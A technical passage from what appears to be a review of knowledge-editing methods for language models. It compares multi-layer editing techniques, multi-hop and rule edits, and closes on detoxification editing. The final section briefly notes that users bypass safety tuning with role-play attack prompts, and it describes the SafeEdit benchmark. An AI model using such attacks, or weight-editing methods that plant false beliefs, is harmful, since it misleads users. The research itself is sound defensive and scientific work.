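4. Edit the layers in order with MEMIT's usual formula, each towards its own target.

The targets are compatible because they all come from one run that ends in the new answer. If layer 4 reaches its target exactly, layers 5–8 reach theirs without being edited. In practice layer 4 falls short, and edits to the later layers correct the remaining error. Each correction starts from the difference between that layer's target and its current state, so it does not depend on a direction taken from layer 8.

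Liu and colleagues compared replay with the alternatives by editing 2,000 CounterFact facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch. All four methods below use a closed-form update, and the one-layer version changes only layer 8. Specificity here means that the most probable output for an unrelated prompt stays the same after the edit.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Generalisation, free generation | Specificity |
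|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 76.2% | 48.3% | 21.0% | 80.5% |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 78.7% | 48.0% | 77.5% |
| BLUE | 98.4% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 81.0% |
| Forward replay | 99.9% | 93.0% | 61.0% | 82.7% |

Editing several layers clearly helped in this test, and so did better targets. BLUE changed fewer layers than MEMIT but generalised better. Replay generalised better than BLUE by three points on the usual test, but by less than one point in free generation, the more realistic measure. Replay's advantage was larger on zsRE, where it left the most probable output unchanged for 75.6% of unrelated prompts, compared with 66.7% for BLUE and 45.3% for MEMIT.

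The benefit of extra layers varied between models. On GPT-J, editing one layer gave 96.6% efficacy and 79.1% generalisation, compared with 99.8% and 91.8% for MEMIT. In free generation on GPT-J, BLUE generalised better than replay, at 69.2% compared with 65.7%. On GPT-2 XL, replay scored well above both MEMIT and BLUE, but AlphaEdit came close to it.

Layer 8 may not have been the best choice for the one-layer comparison. In replay, the first update, at layer 4, by itself left only 37% of the residual, compared with 55% for the update at layer 8. The percentages refer to different targets, so they are not strictly comparable, but editing layer 4 alone with its own target might have narrowed the gap between editing one layer and editing several.

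### How 3% can remain when each layer writes half

After each of its five updates, replay left 37%, 15%, 8%, 5% and 3% of the residual. But Chen and colleagues found that with replay's targets, individual layers wrote only about half of their assigned change, much as they did with equal sharing, and concluded that better targets do not fix this shortfall.

The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues' figure is the fraction of its assignment that one layer writes, while the 3% is what remains after five layers. In replay, each layer is assigned the whole remaining gap to its target. If every layer closes half of that gap, the remainder falls to 50%, 25%, 13%, 6% and 3%. Under equal sharing, each layer is assigned only a share of the residual and writes half of it, so more is left at the end. Replay lets later layers correct the shortfall from earlier ones, though it doesn't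 make any single update more complete.

The fraction that a layer writes also varies from fact to fact. As in MEMIT's formula, it is q/(1 + q), where q depends on the fact's key. In *MetaKE*, Liu, Gao and Wu (2026) found that q was 49 times as large at the 95th percentile as at the 5th on zsRE, but only four to five times as large on CounterFact. If q were 0.2 for one fact and 10 for another, a 50-fold difference, the fractions would be 17% and 91%.

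MetaKE adjusts the target to allow for this loss. It simulates the update at the last layer, tests the model with the simulated weights, and uses the result to improve the target before making the real edit. On zsRE with Llama-3-8B, this raised AlphaEdit's efficacy from 94.3% to 96.8% and its generalisation from 88.4% to 92.5%.

Another option is to repeat the whole MEMIT procedure. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) found that extra rounds on GPT-2 XL helped most with facts whose old answer was still more probable than the new one after the first round. If every round left 36% of the residual, two rounds would leave 13% and three 5%. *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) instead makes the residuals of neighbouring layers orthogonal to prevent duplicate edits.

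### DOW-KE: optimising the weight changes themselves

All these methods choose a target state and then compute a weight change that only partly reaches it. DOW-KE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in August 2026, removes the intermediate target. It builds on the fact that MEMIT's update is a product of two parts:

Δ = RB, where B = K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Each column of R is the vector to write for one fact in the batch. B has one row for each fact and depends only on the keys. For an input key k, the entries of Bk determine how much of each column the layer adds to its output, so B controls when the edit takes effect. AlphaEdit's update has the same form, with a different B.

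The two-dimensional example used for ROME shows how the parts work. The edited key is (1, 1), C = diag(4, 1), and the residual is (0, 2). With λ = 1,

B = (1/9, 4/9).

The value of Bk is 5/9 for the edited key, 1/9 for the common key (1, 0) and 4/9 for the rare key (0, 1). Multiplying these by the residual gives the softer edit described earlier.

DOW-KE keeps B fixed and replaces R with a matrix A, whose entries can take any value. Setting A = (0, 3.6) would shift the edited key's output by the full 2, but it would also shift the outputs for the common and rare keys by 0.4 and 1.6, as ROME does. With one fact and one layer, choosing A freely therefore does not avoid the trade-off between success and preservation. Any advantage must come from choosing what to write for many facts and in several layers together.

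DOW-KE applies the changes to all the edited layers at once, then computes the usual loss on the new answers plus the penalty for changing what kind of thing the subject is. Gradient descent adjusts A in every edited layer, using gradients that pass through the whole model. If the effect of a change in layer 4 weakens or changes direction as it passes through later layers, the loss reflects this, and the optimisation can adjust layer 4 or compensate in other edited layers. For a batch of 100 facts in Llama-3-8B, A has about 410,000 entries per layer, compared with about 59 million in the full down-projection.

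DOW-KE also constrains the update to protect other facts. Like AlphaEdit, it removes the main directions of ordinary keys. It removes them from B, taking out enough directions to account for a chosen share τ of the keys' total squared length, so the protection holds whatever A contains. A similar projection removes from the written vectors the main directions of the layer's outputs on unrelated text. DOW-KE also discards direct gradients to A from tokens before the end of the subject, where the model has not yet read the full name.

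### Results over 20 batches

Chen and colleagues edited 2,000 facts in 20 successive batches of 100. The table gives the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity. The BLUE column gives results for AlphaEdit with BLUE.

| Test set | Model | AlphaEdit | BLUE | Forward replay | DOW-KE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Llama-3-8B | 84.6 | 89.3 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 89.2 | 89.3 | 80.7 | 90.9 |
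| CounterFact | GPT-2 XL | 83.9 | 89.5 | 78.0 | 87.7 |
| zsRE | Llama-3-8B | 57.4 | 57.0 | 56.6 | 60.3 |
| zsRE | GPT-J | 53.8 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 61.1 |
| zsRE | GPT-2 XL | 49.3 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 54.4 |

DOW-KE scored highest in five of the six comparisons. The exception was CounterFact on GPT-2 XL, where BLUE had better specificity (76.6% vs. 71.9%).

DOW-KE's lead is less secure than the table suggests, because the comparison leaves out MEMIT with BLUE. Li and colleagues report a score of 92.0 for that combination on Llama-3-8B and CounterFact, higher than DOW-KE's 90.8. A stricter version of DOW-KE, with τ = 0.7, performed about as well as that combination, with 94.7% generalisation and 84.6% specificity. Baseline results also vary between studies. AlphaEdit's specificity in this test was 67.9% in the figures Chen and colleagues used, but 77.2% in the MetaKE experiments.

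On zsRE, DOW-KE led by three to seven points, but much of this lead came from specificity scores higher than those of the unedited models. On GPT-J, for example, specificity was 27.4% before editing and 34.6% after. Preserving unrelated knowledge alone would not raise this score, so the increase is not evidence of better preservation. DOW-KE's gains in generalisation are easier to interpret. On GPT-2 XL, it scored 95.3%, compared with 89.6% for BLUE.

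Chen and colleagues tested the main parts of the method separately, using Llama-3-8B and CounterFact. They first compared direct optimisation with a version of AlphaEdit that protects keys using the same threshold, and scaled the changes so that specificity was nearly equal. Direct optimisation raised generalisation from 90.1% to 95.6%. Building the protection into the optimisation then raised specificity from 77.9% to 80.2% and left generalisation about the same. Ignoring gradients from the earlier tokens slightly lowered the overall score, because it improved generalisation by 1.0 point but reduced specificity by 1.4. They still chose to ignore these gradients, to tie each change more closely to its subject.

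The threshold τ had a larger effect. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.7 increased specificity from 71.6% to 84.6% and lowered generalisation from 97.5% to 94.7%.

These tests support optimising the final weights directly, but they do not show how much of the improvement comes from coordination between layers. Chen and colleagues say they did not separately validate how the method divides work among the layers. A comparison with direct optimisation of one layer would help to show how much coordination contributes.

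### One batch or twenty

Forward replay performed best in a single batch but poorly in the 20-batch test. The difference was largest on GPT-2 XL. With 2,000 CounterFact facts in one batch, replay had 99.6% efficacy and 93.6% generalisation. In 20 batches, these fell to 96.1% and 88.8%, and specificity was 59.5%, compared with 66.4% for AlphaEdit. On Llama-3-8B, replay was about level with AlphaEdit.

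No published experiment isolates the cause. One possibility is that replay makes larger weight changes, whose damage accumulates over 20 batches. If every layer writes half the remaining gap, the squares of the five changes add up to 0.33, compared with 0.13 under equal sharing. However, larger changes should also give replay worse specificity than MEMIT in a single batch, and its specificity there was better. Targets designed for the early layers may require smaller changes in those layers, which would offset the damage at first.

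Another possibility is that the record of earlier edits becomes outdated. Liu and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that changing an early layer alters the keys in later ones, so the keys and residuals stored for those layers no longer match the model. The next batch of edits then protects keys that the model no longer produces. Replay may be especially vulnerable because it makes its largest change in the first layer and then edits four more, whereas BLUE edits only one layer after its first.

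The weak results may also be partly due to the setup. Chen and colleagues ran replay themselves because its developers had not published results for 20 batches, and different settings might have worked better. An experiment that edited the same facts in one, five and 20 batches, and recomputed the stored keys before each batch in some runs, would help separate these explanations.

### LOKI: different layers for different facts

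*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate target two months before DOW-KE. Like DOW-KE, it optimises weights directly, but it edits one fact at a time and chooses the layers for each fact. It scores every layer with a measure of statistical dependence, and favours layers whose activity depends strongly on the model's final output and weakly on its input.

LOKI limits each change to the null space of the existing weight matrix W, the input directions for which W returns zero, so it needs no sample of ordinary keys. In Llama-3-8B, W maps 14,336 dimensions to 4,096, so its null space has at least 10,240 dimensions. Eskandar and colleagues argue that directions absent from the keys during training should lie in this null space. This does not guarantee that edits leave ordinary keys unaffected, because the null space may also contain directions those keys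 use. In a test of 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, specificity was 88% with the restriction and 49% without it.

In the same test, LOKI had 91% efficacy and 87% generalisation. AlphaEdit had 76% efficacy, 88% generalisation and 65% specificity. Restricting LOKI to AlphaEdit's layers 4–8 lowered its efficacy to 81% and its generalisation to 65%. Since LOKI usually chose later layers, some of this difference may come from using later layers rather than from choosing layers separately for each fact.

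DOW-KE fixes in advance which keys an edit will respond to, while LOKI learns this during optimisation. DOW-KE also coordinates the facts within a batch. The published results do not show which approach is better, because LOKI was tested with 1,000 separate weight changes and DOW-KE with 20.

### Computing costs

The methods differ mainly in how many times they search for a target and how much of the model each search covers.

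| Method | Searches per fact | Layers changed in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | One | 1 |
| MEMIT or AlphaEdit | One | 5 |
| BLUE | Two | 2 |
| Forward replay | One, plus a short forward run | 5 |
| DOW-KE | None; joint optimisation for the whole batch | 5 |
| LOKI | None; separate optimisation for each fact | Chosen for each fact |

Liu and colleagues say that BLUE doubles the computation needed to find targets, yet Li and colleagues found it faster than the original methods in nearly every case. Batch size probably explains the difference. Li and colleagues timed single edits, for which updating two layers instead of five saves much of the computation. In a large batch, the search for targets takes most of the time, as it did for MEMIT on GPT-J, so a second full search could nearly double the total. The second search may finish early, however, because the first update has already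 made much of the needed change. BLUE also reduced AlphaEdit's peak memory on Llama-3-8B by about 3%.

Forward replay uses nearly the same amount of compute as MEMIT, since the extra forward run covers only four layers. DOW-KE avoids separate target searches, but at every optimisation step it has to run the model with all the changes in place and backpropagate gradients to the first edited layer.

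LOKI took an average of 17.6 seconds per edit, compared with 20.2 for AlphaEdit. It also doesn't need statistics on ordinary keys, which took about 56 hours to collect for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one A100 GPU. That preparation would add more than three minutes per edit over 1,000 edits, but only about two seconds per edit over 100,000.

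## Multi-hop facts and rules: editing separate groups of layers

All the methods described so far assume that the model looks up a fact in one place, usually the early or middle MLPs at the subject's last token. But answering some questions requires the same fact later in the computation, after the edited layers have run. Since 2024, researchers have tried separate edits at different depths, mainly for questions that chain several facts and for mathematical and physical rules.

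### One fact, two lookups

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. After the edit, the model should complete "The capital of the country where Pablo Picasso was born is" with "Hartford". That takes two facts, or hops: Picasso was born in Spain, and Spain's capital is Hartford. The prompt doesn't mention Spain, which is the middle step, or bridge.

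An edit to layers 3–8 of GPT-J changes what the model retrieves for the key it computes at the word "Spain". In the Picasso prompt, no token produces that key in those layers. If the model identifies the country as Spain only in later layers, it retrieves the capital from layers that the edit did not change, and outputs "Madrid".

Editing the first hop is easier for this kind of method. If the editor changes Picasso's birthplace to Japan, the edited subject does appear in the prompt, so the early change takes effect. The model then only has to recall that Japan's capital is Tokyo, which it already knows.

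Zhang and colleagues tested both cases with PMET on GPT-J, using about 300 two-hop questions for each. The edited model answered 64.3% correctly when the edit concerned the first hop, but only 2.9% when it concerned the second. With the original facts, the unedited model had answered 50.6% of the first-hop questions and 41.7% of the second-hop questions correctly, so the second-hop questions had not been much harder for it.

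### Evidence for a later lookup

To see when the bridge appears, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, which treats an internal state as if it were the model's final state and converts it into scores for vocabulary words. At the last token of two-hop prompts, the bridge was most visible in layers 15–17 and the answer in layers 21–24. When the prompt named the subject directly, the subject showed no such peak before the answer emerged.

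This order does not prove that the model uses the bridge to find the answer. To test this, the researchers altered the state at the last token to suppress the bridge's words while leaving the scores of other words nearly unchanged. Suppressing the bridge's words in layers 17–19 lowered the probability of the final answer, but suppressing an unrelated word had no clear effect.

They repeated the test on MLP outputs, found an effect in layers 17–21, and concluded that these deeper MLPs retrieve the second fact. The support for this last step is weaker because the MLP test, as they describe it, alters one module's output and reads the answer's probability from that same output. It can show that the bridge and the answer overlap in that output, but not that the MLP uses the bridge to retrieve the answer. Successful edits to those layers are better evidence that the layers matter.

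### IFMET: a second edit in deeper layers

IFMET, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on these findings, runs PMET twice:

1. Using the ordinary prompt "The capital city of Spain is", edit layers 3–8 at the subject's last token.
2. Find facts that lead to Spain, and turn them into two-hop prompts such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is".
3. Using those prompts, with "Hartford" as the answer, edit layers 16–20 at the last token of the prompt.

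By layer 16, the key at the last token should reflect "Spain", whether the prompt leads there through Barcelona or Picasso. An edit computed from one prompt can therefore work for the other. The linking facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and the researchers kept only those the model already got right.

They tested IFMET on MQuAKE-3K, a set of about 3,000 cases with questions of two to four hops, each with one or more changed facts. The table shows accuracy on GPT-J by where the changed facts fall in the chain, with and without prompting the model to write out its reasoning.

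| Changed facts | PMET | IFMET | PMET, written reasoning | IFMET, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of chain | 12.1% | 20.2% | 19.8% | 31.7% |
| Middle of chain | 16.1% | 15.3% | 14.3% | 19.5% |
| End of chain | 6.5% | 33.4% | 11.9% | 35.2% |
| All cases | 11.2% | 23.0% | 17.0% | 31.0% |

The gain was largest at the end of the chain, as expected if the lookup happens later. IFMET helped with facts in the middle only when the model wrote out its reasoning, even though those facts also have an unstated subject. The unedited model happened to give the new answer in 16.9% of those cases. An IFMET edit took 9.7 seconds on average, compared with 5.0 for PMET.

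### Added layers or added prompts

IFMET adds both new sites and new prompts, so its overall score cannot show which of them helps. A separate test on part of MQuAKE varied them independently.

| Version | Multi-hop accuracy, GPT-J | Multi-hop accuracy, Llama-2-7B | Specificity, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET in early layers | 15.9% | 16.4% | 78.6% |
| Deeper layers added, ordinary prompts | 17.7% | 19.4% | 77.7% |
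| Two-hop prompts added, early layers only | 15.1% | 15.3% | 70.3% |
| Deeper layers and two-hop prompts (IFMET) | 28.4% | 28.4% | 69.9% |
| IFMET without its first edit | 23.1% | 25.8% | 62.6% |

On GPT-J, editing the deeper layers alone added less than two points and using two-hop prompts alone added nothing, but together they added more than 12 points. The likely reason is that a locate-then-edit method needs a prompt to produce the key it will edit. Only a two-hop prompt produces the key that the deeper layers receive when "Spain" is unstated, and at layers 3–8 the last token does not yet carry that information. Making the second edit at a token other than the last lowered IFMET's accuracy on GPT-J to 18.1%.

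The prompts may still make the test easier, because Zhang and colleagues built them from the same kinds of relation as the test questions. The gain does not depend on Wikidata, however, since accuracy was 26.9% when Llama-2-7B supplied the linking facts itself. The drop in specificity seems to come from the prompts, since also editing deeper layers with ordinary prompts barely changed specificity.

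He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, edited more sites without adding any prompts. They ran ROME separately at several layers of GPT-J and then put all the edited matrices into one model, a method they call Redundant Editing. Each edit is strong enough to produce the answer alone, unlike the partial edits MEMIT makes at each layer.

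| Edited layers | Two-hop accuracy, first fact edited | Two-hop accuracy, second fact edited | CounterFact specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 50.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

Average two-hop accuracy rose from 16.1% with layer 5 alone to 31.6% with six layers, but this is poor evidence of better reasoning. When the edit concerns the second hop, the correct answer is the word that the edit inserted, so a model that outputs "Hartford" too readily will answer correctly. The six-layer model's specificity of 17.0% suggests that it was doing something like this, and its text also became very repetitive. On the questions with an edited second hop, its accuracy on the unedited first fact fell from 74.9% to 50.1%.

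The same objection applies less strongly to IFMET's gains at the end of the chain, because its specificity fell by only about nine points.

### Choosing modules from a circuit

Later editors choose their sites more finely. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, introduce MCircKE, which changes attention modules as well as MLPs. It begins with a two-hop prompt about the original facts and a matching prompt about someone else, for example by replacing the football coach Fernando Santos with Lionel Messi. For every connection between modules, it multiplies the difference in the signal between the two prompts by the average sensitivity of the answer to that signal:

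score ≈ (clean signal − corrupted signal) × average gradient.

MCircKE keeps the few thousand connections whose scores are largest in magnitude as the circuit for that question. It then fine-tunes only the matrices in the circuit, using low-rank changes (LoRA). The training data contains the single edited fact and no multi-hop questions.

*CaKE* (2025), a competing method, relies on prompts instead. It fine-tunes the model on extra reasoning tasks built around each new fact, to train the model to use that fact. Zhao and colleagues compared CaKE with MCircKE on a version of MQuAKE-3K, and also trained MCircKE on CaKE's prompts.

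| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.0% | 12.5% | 23.2% |
| LoRA across the whole model | 24.1% | 25.6% | 9.8% |
| CaKE | 35.0% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
| MCircKE | 50.4% | 49.0% | 59.3% |
| MCircKE with CaKE's prompts | 47.3% | 49.4% | – |

With well-chosen sites, the added prompts made little difference overall. On GPT-2 XL, they raised accuracy on four-hop questions from 45.5% to 53.2% but lowered it on two-hop questions from 64.8% to 58.1%.

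The comparison with LoRA probably exaggerates the value of the sites. On GPT-2 XL, the model trained with LoRA throughout correctly answered only 52.9% of direct questions about the edited facts, compared with 73.9% for MCircKE, so it had not learned many of the facts in the first place. MCircKE also uses multi-hop prompts to find its circuit, though it does not train on them. Its lead over CaKE shrank to three points on GPT-J, the largest of these models.

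Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, leave attention unchanged and look for two groups of MLP layers. "Value" layers contain units that raise the probability of the answer, and "query" layers contain units that activate those value units. ACE edits both groups using multi-hop prompts. On a filtered version of MQuAKE-3K, it scored 58.2% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 28.8% for ROME, the best of the other editors. On GPT-J, ACE scored 46.5% and MEMIT 38.6%, but when only one fact in the chain had changed, MEMIT scored 64.3% and ACE 45.3%.

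ACE also tests leaving out some of the chosen layers while keeping the multi-hop prompts. On Qwen3-8B, skipping the three most important query layers lowered accuracy to 45.3%, and skipping the two most important value layers lowered it to 34.7%. The layers clearly matter to the method, but the second result partly reflects weaker edits, since efficacy on the edited fact itself fell from 99.4% to 71.9%. The paper's account of GPT-J's layers is also doubtful, because it places the value layers at 28–30 and the model has only 28 layers.

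### LEGIBLE: changing the target instead of the sites

The strongest recent results on multi-hop questions come from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), whose method adds no trainable sites or multi-hop prompts. The paper studies edits to the first hop. A model fine-tuned on the fact that a woman is now a citizen of Japan answers correctly when asked directly about her citizenship. But when asked who is head of state of the country she is a citizen of, it often names the leader of her old country or answers "Japan".

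Fine-tuning therefore has the opposite weakness from PMET. In Shi's tests, models edited by plain fine-tuning answered 81–89% of two-hop questions correctly when the answer was the newly inserted word, but only about 30% when that word was the bridge to another fact. Which hop is harder depends on where the edit acts. An early-layer edit changes the information about the subject that reaches later layers, so the model can go on to use it. Fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to produce a word near the output, and the middle layers still represent the old country.

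Shi confirmed this by replacing one internal state in the fine-tuned models, at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge. The replacement was the state that the unedited model computes for the new entity in a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan". On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on the training method, so the model could still perform the second lookup once it received the right country.

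LEGIBLE trains the model to produce a similar state by itself. It adds two terms to the usual fine-tuning loss:

L = L(text) + w (L(read) + L(keep)), where L(read) = |h − e|² / |e|².

Here h is the edited model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the unedited model's state for "Japan" in the neutral sentence, at the same layer. That layer is where the second lookup finishes reading the bridge, which is layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. L(keep) penalises changes to the corresponding states for three other people, and w is 3.

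The table gives accuracy on 213 questions in which the edited fact supplies the bridge.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

LEGIBLE also protected neighbouring facts better. On Qwen2.5-7B, the edited model kept 66% of its correct answers about other subjects with the same relation, compared with 42% after plain fine-tuning.

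All three training methods adjust the same attention and MLP matrices throughout the model, so LEGIBLE's advantage comes from specifying an internal state as well as an answer. CaKE's reasoning prompts did not help on these questions, and Shi found that CaKE's gains came from questions whose answers appeared in its training text. However, LEGIBLE uses extra phrases that closely resemble the first half of the test questions. Each MQuAKE case also had its own set of LoRA changes, which is much easier than keeping thousands of edits in one model.

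### Rules as formulas, descriptions and examples

A rule can also need edits at several depths, because a model has to state it and apply it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, built RuleEdit-200 to test this. It contains 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each altered to make it false and written in three forms. One of them changes the geometric mean of two numbers from √(ab) to √(a + b):

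| Form | What the edited model should produce |
|---|---|
| Formula | G = √(a + b) |
| Description | "taking the square root of the sum of the numbers" |
| Numerical instance | For 16 and 9, G = √(16 + 9) = 5 |

The true geometric mean of 16 and 9 is 12, so a model that still follows the original rule will give a different number.

Causal tracing suggested different sites for different forms. In GPT-J, restoring MLP states at the subject's last token had the strongest effect in layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13–15 for instances. The effect also peaked in earlier layers for formulas and descriptions than for instances in the other three models, at layers 3–5 and 12–14 in Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and at layers 7–9 and 15–16 in LLaMA-3-8B. The traces for each form used 200 distinct prompts, repeated five times to make 1,000.

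DMLE (Distributed Multi-Layer Editing) applies MEMIT's update to two groups of layers. It solves for one change to the early group that fits both the formula and its description, then computes a separate change to the middle group for the instance. For the geometric mean in GPT-J, the early layers would store √(a + b) and its description in words, while the middle layers would store the worked example.

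Two measures test whether the model learned the rule as a whole. Instance portability measures how well the model applies the edited rule to numbers, and rule understanding measures how consistent it is across all three forms. Over the four models, DMLE beat the best alternative by an average of 13.91 points in instance portability and 50.19 points in rule understanding. In every case, the best alternative was putting the new rule in the prompt without changing the weights.

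DMLE was less reliable on LLaMA-3-8B, where it produced the requested answer for only 54.2% of edits, compared with 95.2% for prompting and 63.7% for ROME. This low score probably comes from MEMIT, which scored 53.5%. DMLE still had the highest scores on both rule measures, but its lead in instance portability was less than three points.

### How much the separate layers contribute

The main comparison gives DMLE more data than the rival methods. DMLE received the formula, description and worked example for each rule. With the rival methods, Wang and colleagues edited each form separately and averaged the results, so a model taught only the formula had to generalise to the description and the worked example.

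Their ablation can separate the effects of the extra forms, the choice of layers and the joint update. The fixed-layer versions use one standard block of consecutive layers.

| Version | Instance portability, Qwen2-7B | Rule understanding, Qwen2-7B | Instance portability, LLaMA-3-8B | Rule understanding, LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 39.9% | 19.6% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
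| All forms, fixed layers, separate updates | 50.6% | 82.5% | 35.5% | 42.3% |
| All forms, fixed layers, joint update | 51.4% | 84.3% | 37.3% | 43.0% |
| All forms, early and middle layers, separate updates | 63.9% | 84.9% | 40.4% | 44.3% |
| DMLE | 64.6% | 87.6% | 41.2% | 45.9% |

On Qwen2-7B, DMLE scored 68 points higher than MEMIT on rule understanding. Using all three forms of the rule accounted for about 63 of those points, even with all the updates in the same block of layers. Moving the updates to early and middle layers added just over two points, and combining the formula with the description added nearly three.

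The choice of layers mattered more for instance portability. Training on all three forms added about 11 points, and separating the layers added another 13. On LLaMA-3-8B, the corresponding gains were 9 and 5 points. Separating the layers therefore seems to help the model apply a rule to numbers, while most of the improvement in consistency comes from training on all three forms.

Even the 13 points may not show that tracing found the right layers. Three updates to one block can interfere with one another, so moving the instance to almost any other block might have helped. Swapping the two groups, putting instances in the early layers and formulas in the middle ones, would test this. This control is especially important because Hase and colleagues found that tracing poorly predicts where an individual fact is easiest to edit.

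### Editing at the relation instead of the subject

The token position of an edit can matter as much as the layer. ROME and MEMIT edit at the subject, before the model has read the relation, so changing one fact can affect everything the model recalls about that subject. In an example from *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), using ROME to change the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship from German to British also changed other facts about him, including his club, which went from Germany's BVB to Manchester United.

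They repeated causal tracing, adding noise to the relation's words ("is a citizen of") instead of the subject's. Restoring MLP states at the last relation token recovered 2.23 percentage points on average in GPT-2 XL, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. Words related to the relation also became more prominent at the last relation token up to about layer 36 of 48.

The RETS method edits one MLP at the last relation token, where the model has read both the subject and the relation. The edited MLP is in layer 36 of GPT-2 XL or layer 18 of GPT-J. The keys for "Marco Reus is a citizen of" and "Lionel Messi is a citizen of" are likely to be similar, so an edit to one person's citizenship can also change other people's. To counter this, RETS adds keys from prompts about other subjects to C, the matrix of ordinary keys that limits side effects in ROME's formula.

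The researchers extended CounterFact with questions about other facts concerning the edited subject. Efficacy was at least 99.9% for every version in the table.

| Model | Method | Generalisation | Specificity, other subjects | Specificity, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS without subject constraint | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% |
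| GPT-J | ROME | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | RETS | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-J | RETS without subject constraint | 82.0% | 23.7% | 90.7% |

The usual CounterFact score does not measure ROME's weakness, because its specificity questions are only about other subjects. RETS largely fixes this weakness, but its generalisation score is about 25 points lower, probably because a paraphrase changes the relation's wording more than the subject's name. RETS also makes the generated text more repetitive.

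Liu and colleagues tested the subject's last token and the prompt's last token as alternative positions for an edit, so it is unclear whether dividing an edit between them would combine their strengths. IFMET edits at both positions, but its tests did not include other facts about the edited subject.

### Different kinds of learning at different depths

The best depth may also depend on what the model has to learn. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on five kinds of task, using LoRA in the early, middle or late layers or throughout the model. Each region contained eight of the 32 layers. They measured acquisition (success on direct and reworded prompts), transfer (success in new situations) and boundedness (not applying the lesson where it does not belong).

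The table compares the whole model with the best region for each task. For a new word, early layers were best for acquisition and boundedness but not for transfer.

| What the model learned | Region | Acquisition, region / whole model | Transfer, region / whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new word for a known concept | Early | 97.2% / 99.7% | 40.6% / 84.9% |
| A fact | Late | 52.1% / 89.6% | 63.1% / 82.0% |
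| When to take a certain action | Middle | 88.0% / 94.0% | 90.4% / 94.2% |
| A causal rule | Middle | 98.5% / 100.0% | 68.0% / 80.2% |
| A procedure | Middle | 75.6% / 82.7% | 62.4% / 68.7% |

Training the whole model always gave better acquisition and transfer, but sometimes reduced boundedness. For new words, boundedness was 68.0% after training the early layers and 39.7% after training the whole model. In the behavioural task, late layers were better for learning the action, with 93.1% acquisition, while middle layers were better for withholding it when the condition did not apply, with boundedness of 85.8% compared with 64.2%.

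The result for facts seems to conflict with the fine-tuning sweep of 160 sites, where almost every layer could learn new facts and early layers generalised best. The amount of training may explain the difference. Ramnauth and Scassellati used the fewest examples that worked well when they trained the whole model, so a region that learns more slowly would score poorly even if it could eventually store the fact. The main patterns still held when they adjusted the LoRA ranks to give the regions and the whole model about the same number of trainable parameters.

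In four other models, training late layers again transferred facts better than training early ones, and training middle layers kept behaviour within its intended limits better than training late ones. But the type of task explained only 25.0% of the variation in the results, while the choice of model explained 34.2%, so the layers that work best in one model may not work best in another. The study trained only one region at a time, so it did not test whether separate changes to the middle and late layers would teach a model both the action and when to withhold it.

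## Detoxification edits on safety-tuned chat models

Safety tuning teaches a chat model the conditional behaviour of refusing harmful requests and answering the rest. Users can often get round it with an attack prompt, which wraps the harmful question in role-play or some other distraction. Detoxification edits are meant to make the model safer, but ROME and MEMIT don't suit the task because they need a subject token. Researchers have instead tuned one layer on an example refusal, adjusted selected neurons, or removed directions linked to toxic language from many layers.

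### DINM: one layer and one example

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test set, SafeEdit, and an editing method, DINM. SafeEdit combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts, and includes a safe and an unsafe reply for each case. Defence success is the share of edits after which the model replies safely to the prompt used for the edit. Defence generalisation is the average share of safe replies across four variations of that prompt: the question without the attack prompt, a new attack prompt, a new question, and a new question with a new attack prompt. A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies labels each reply as safe or unsafe.

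DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) needs only one example, made up of an attack, a safe reply and an unsafe reply:

1. Run the model on both replies and record the residual stream after each layer.
2. Choose the layer where the two states are furthest apart, which is the l that maximises |h_safe(l) − h_unsafe(l)|.
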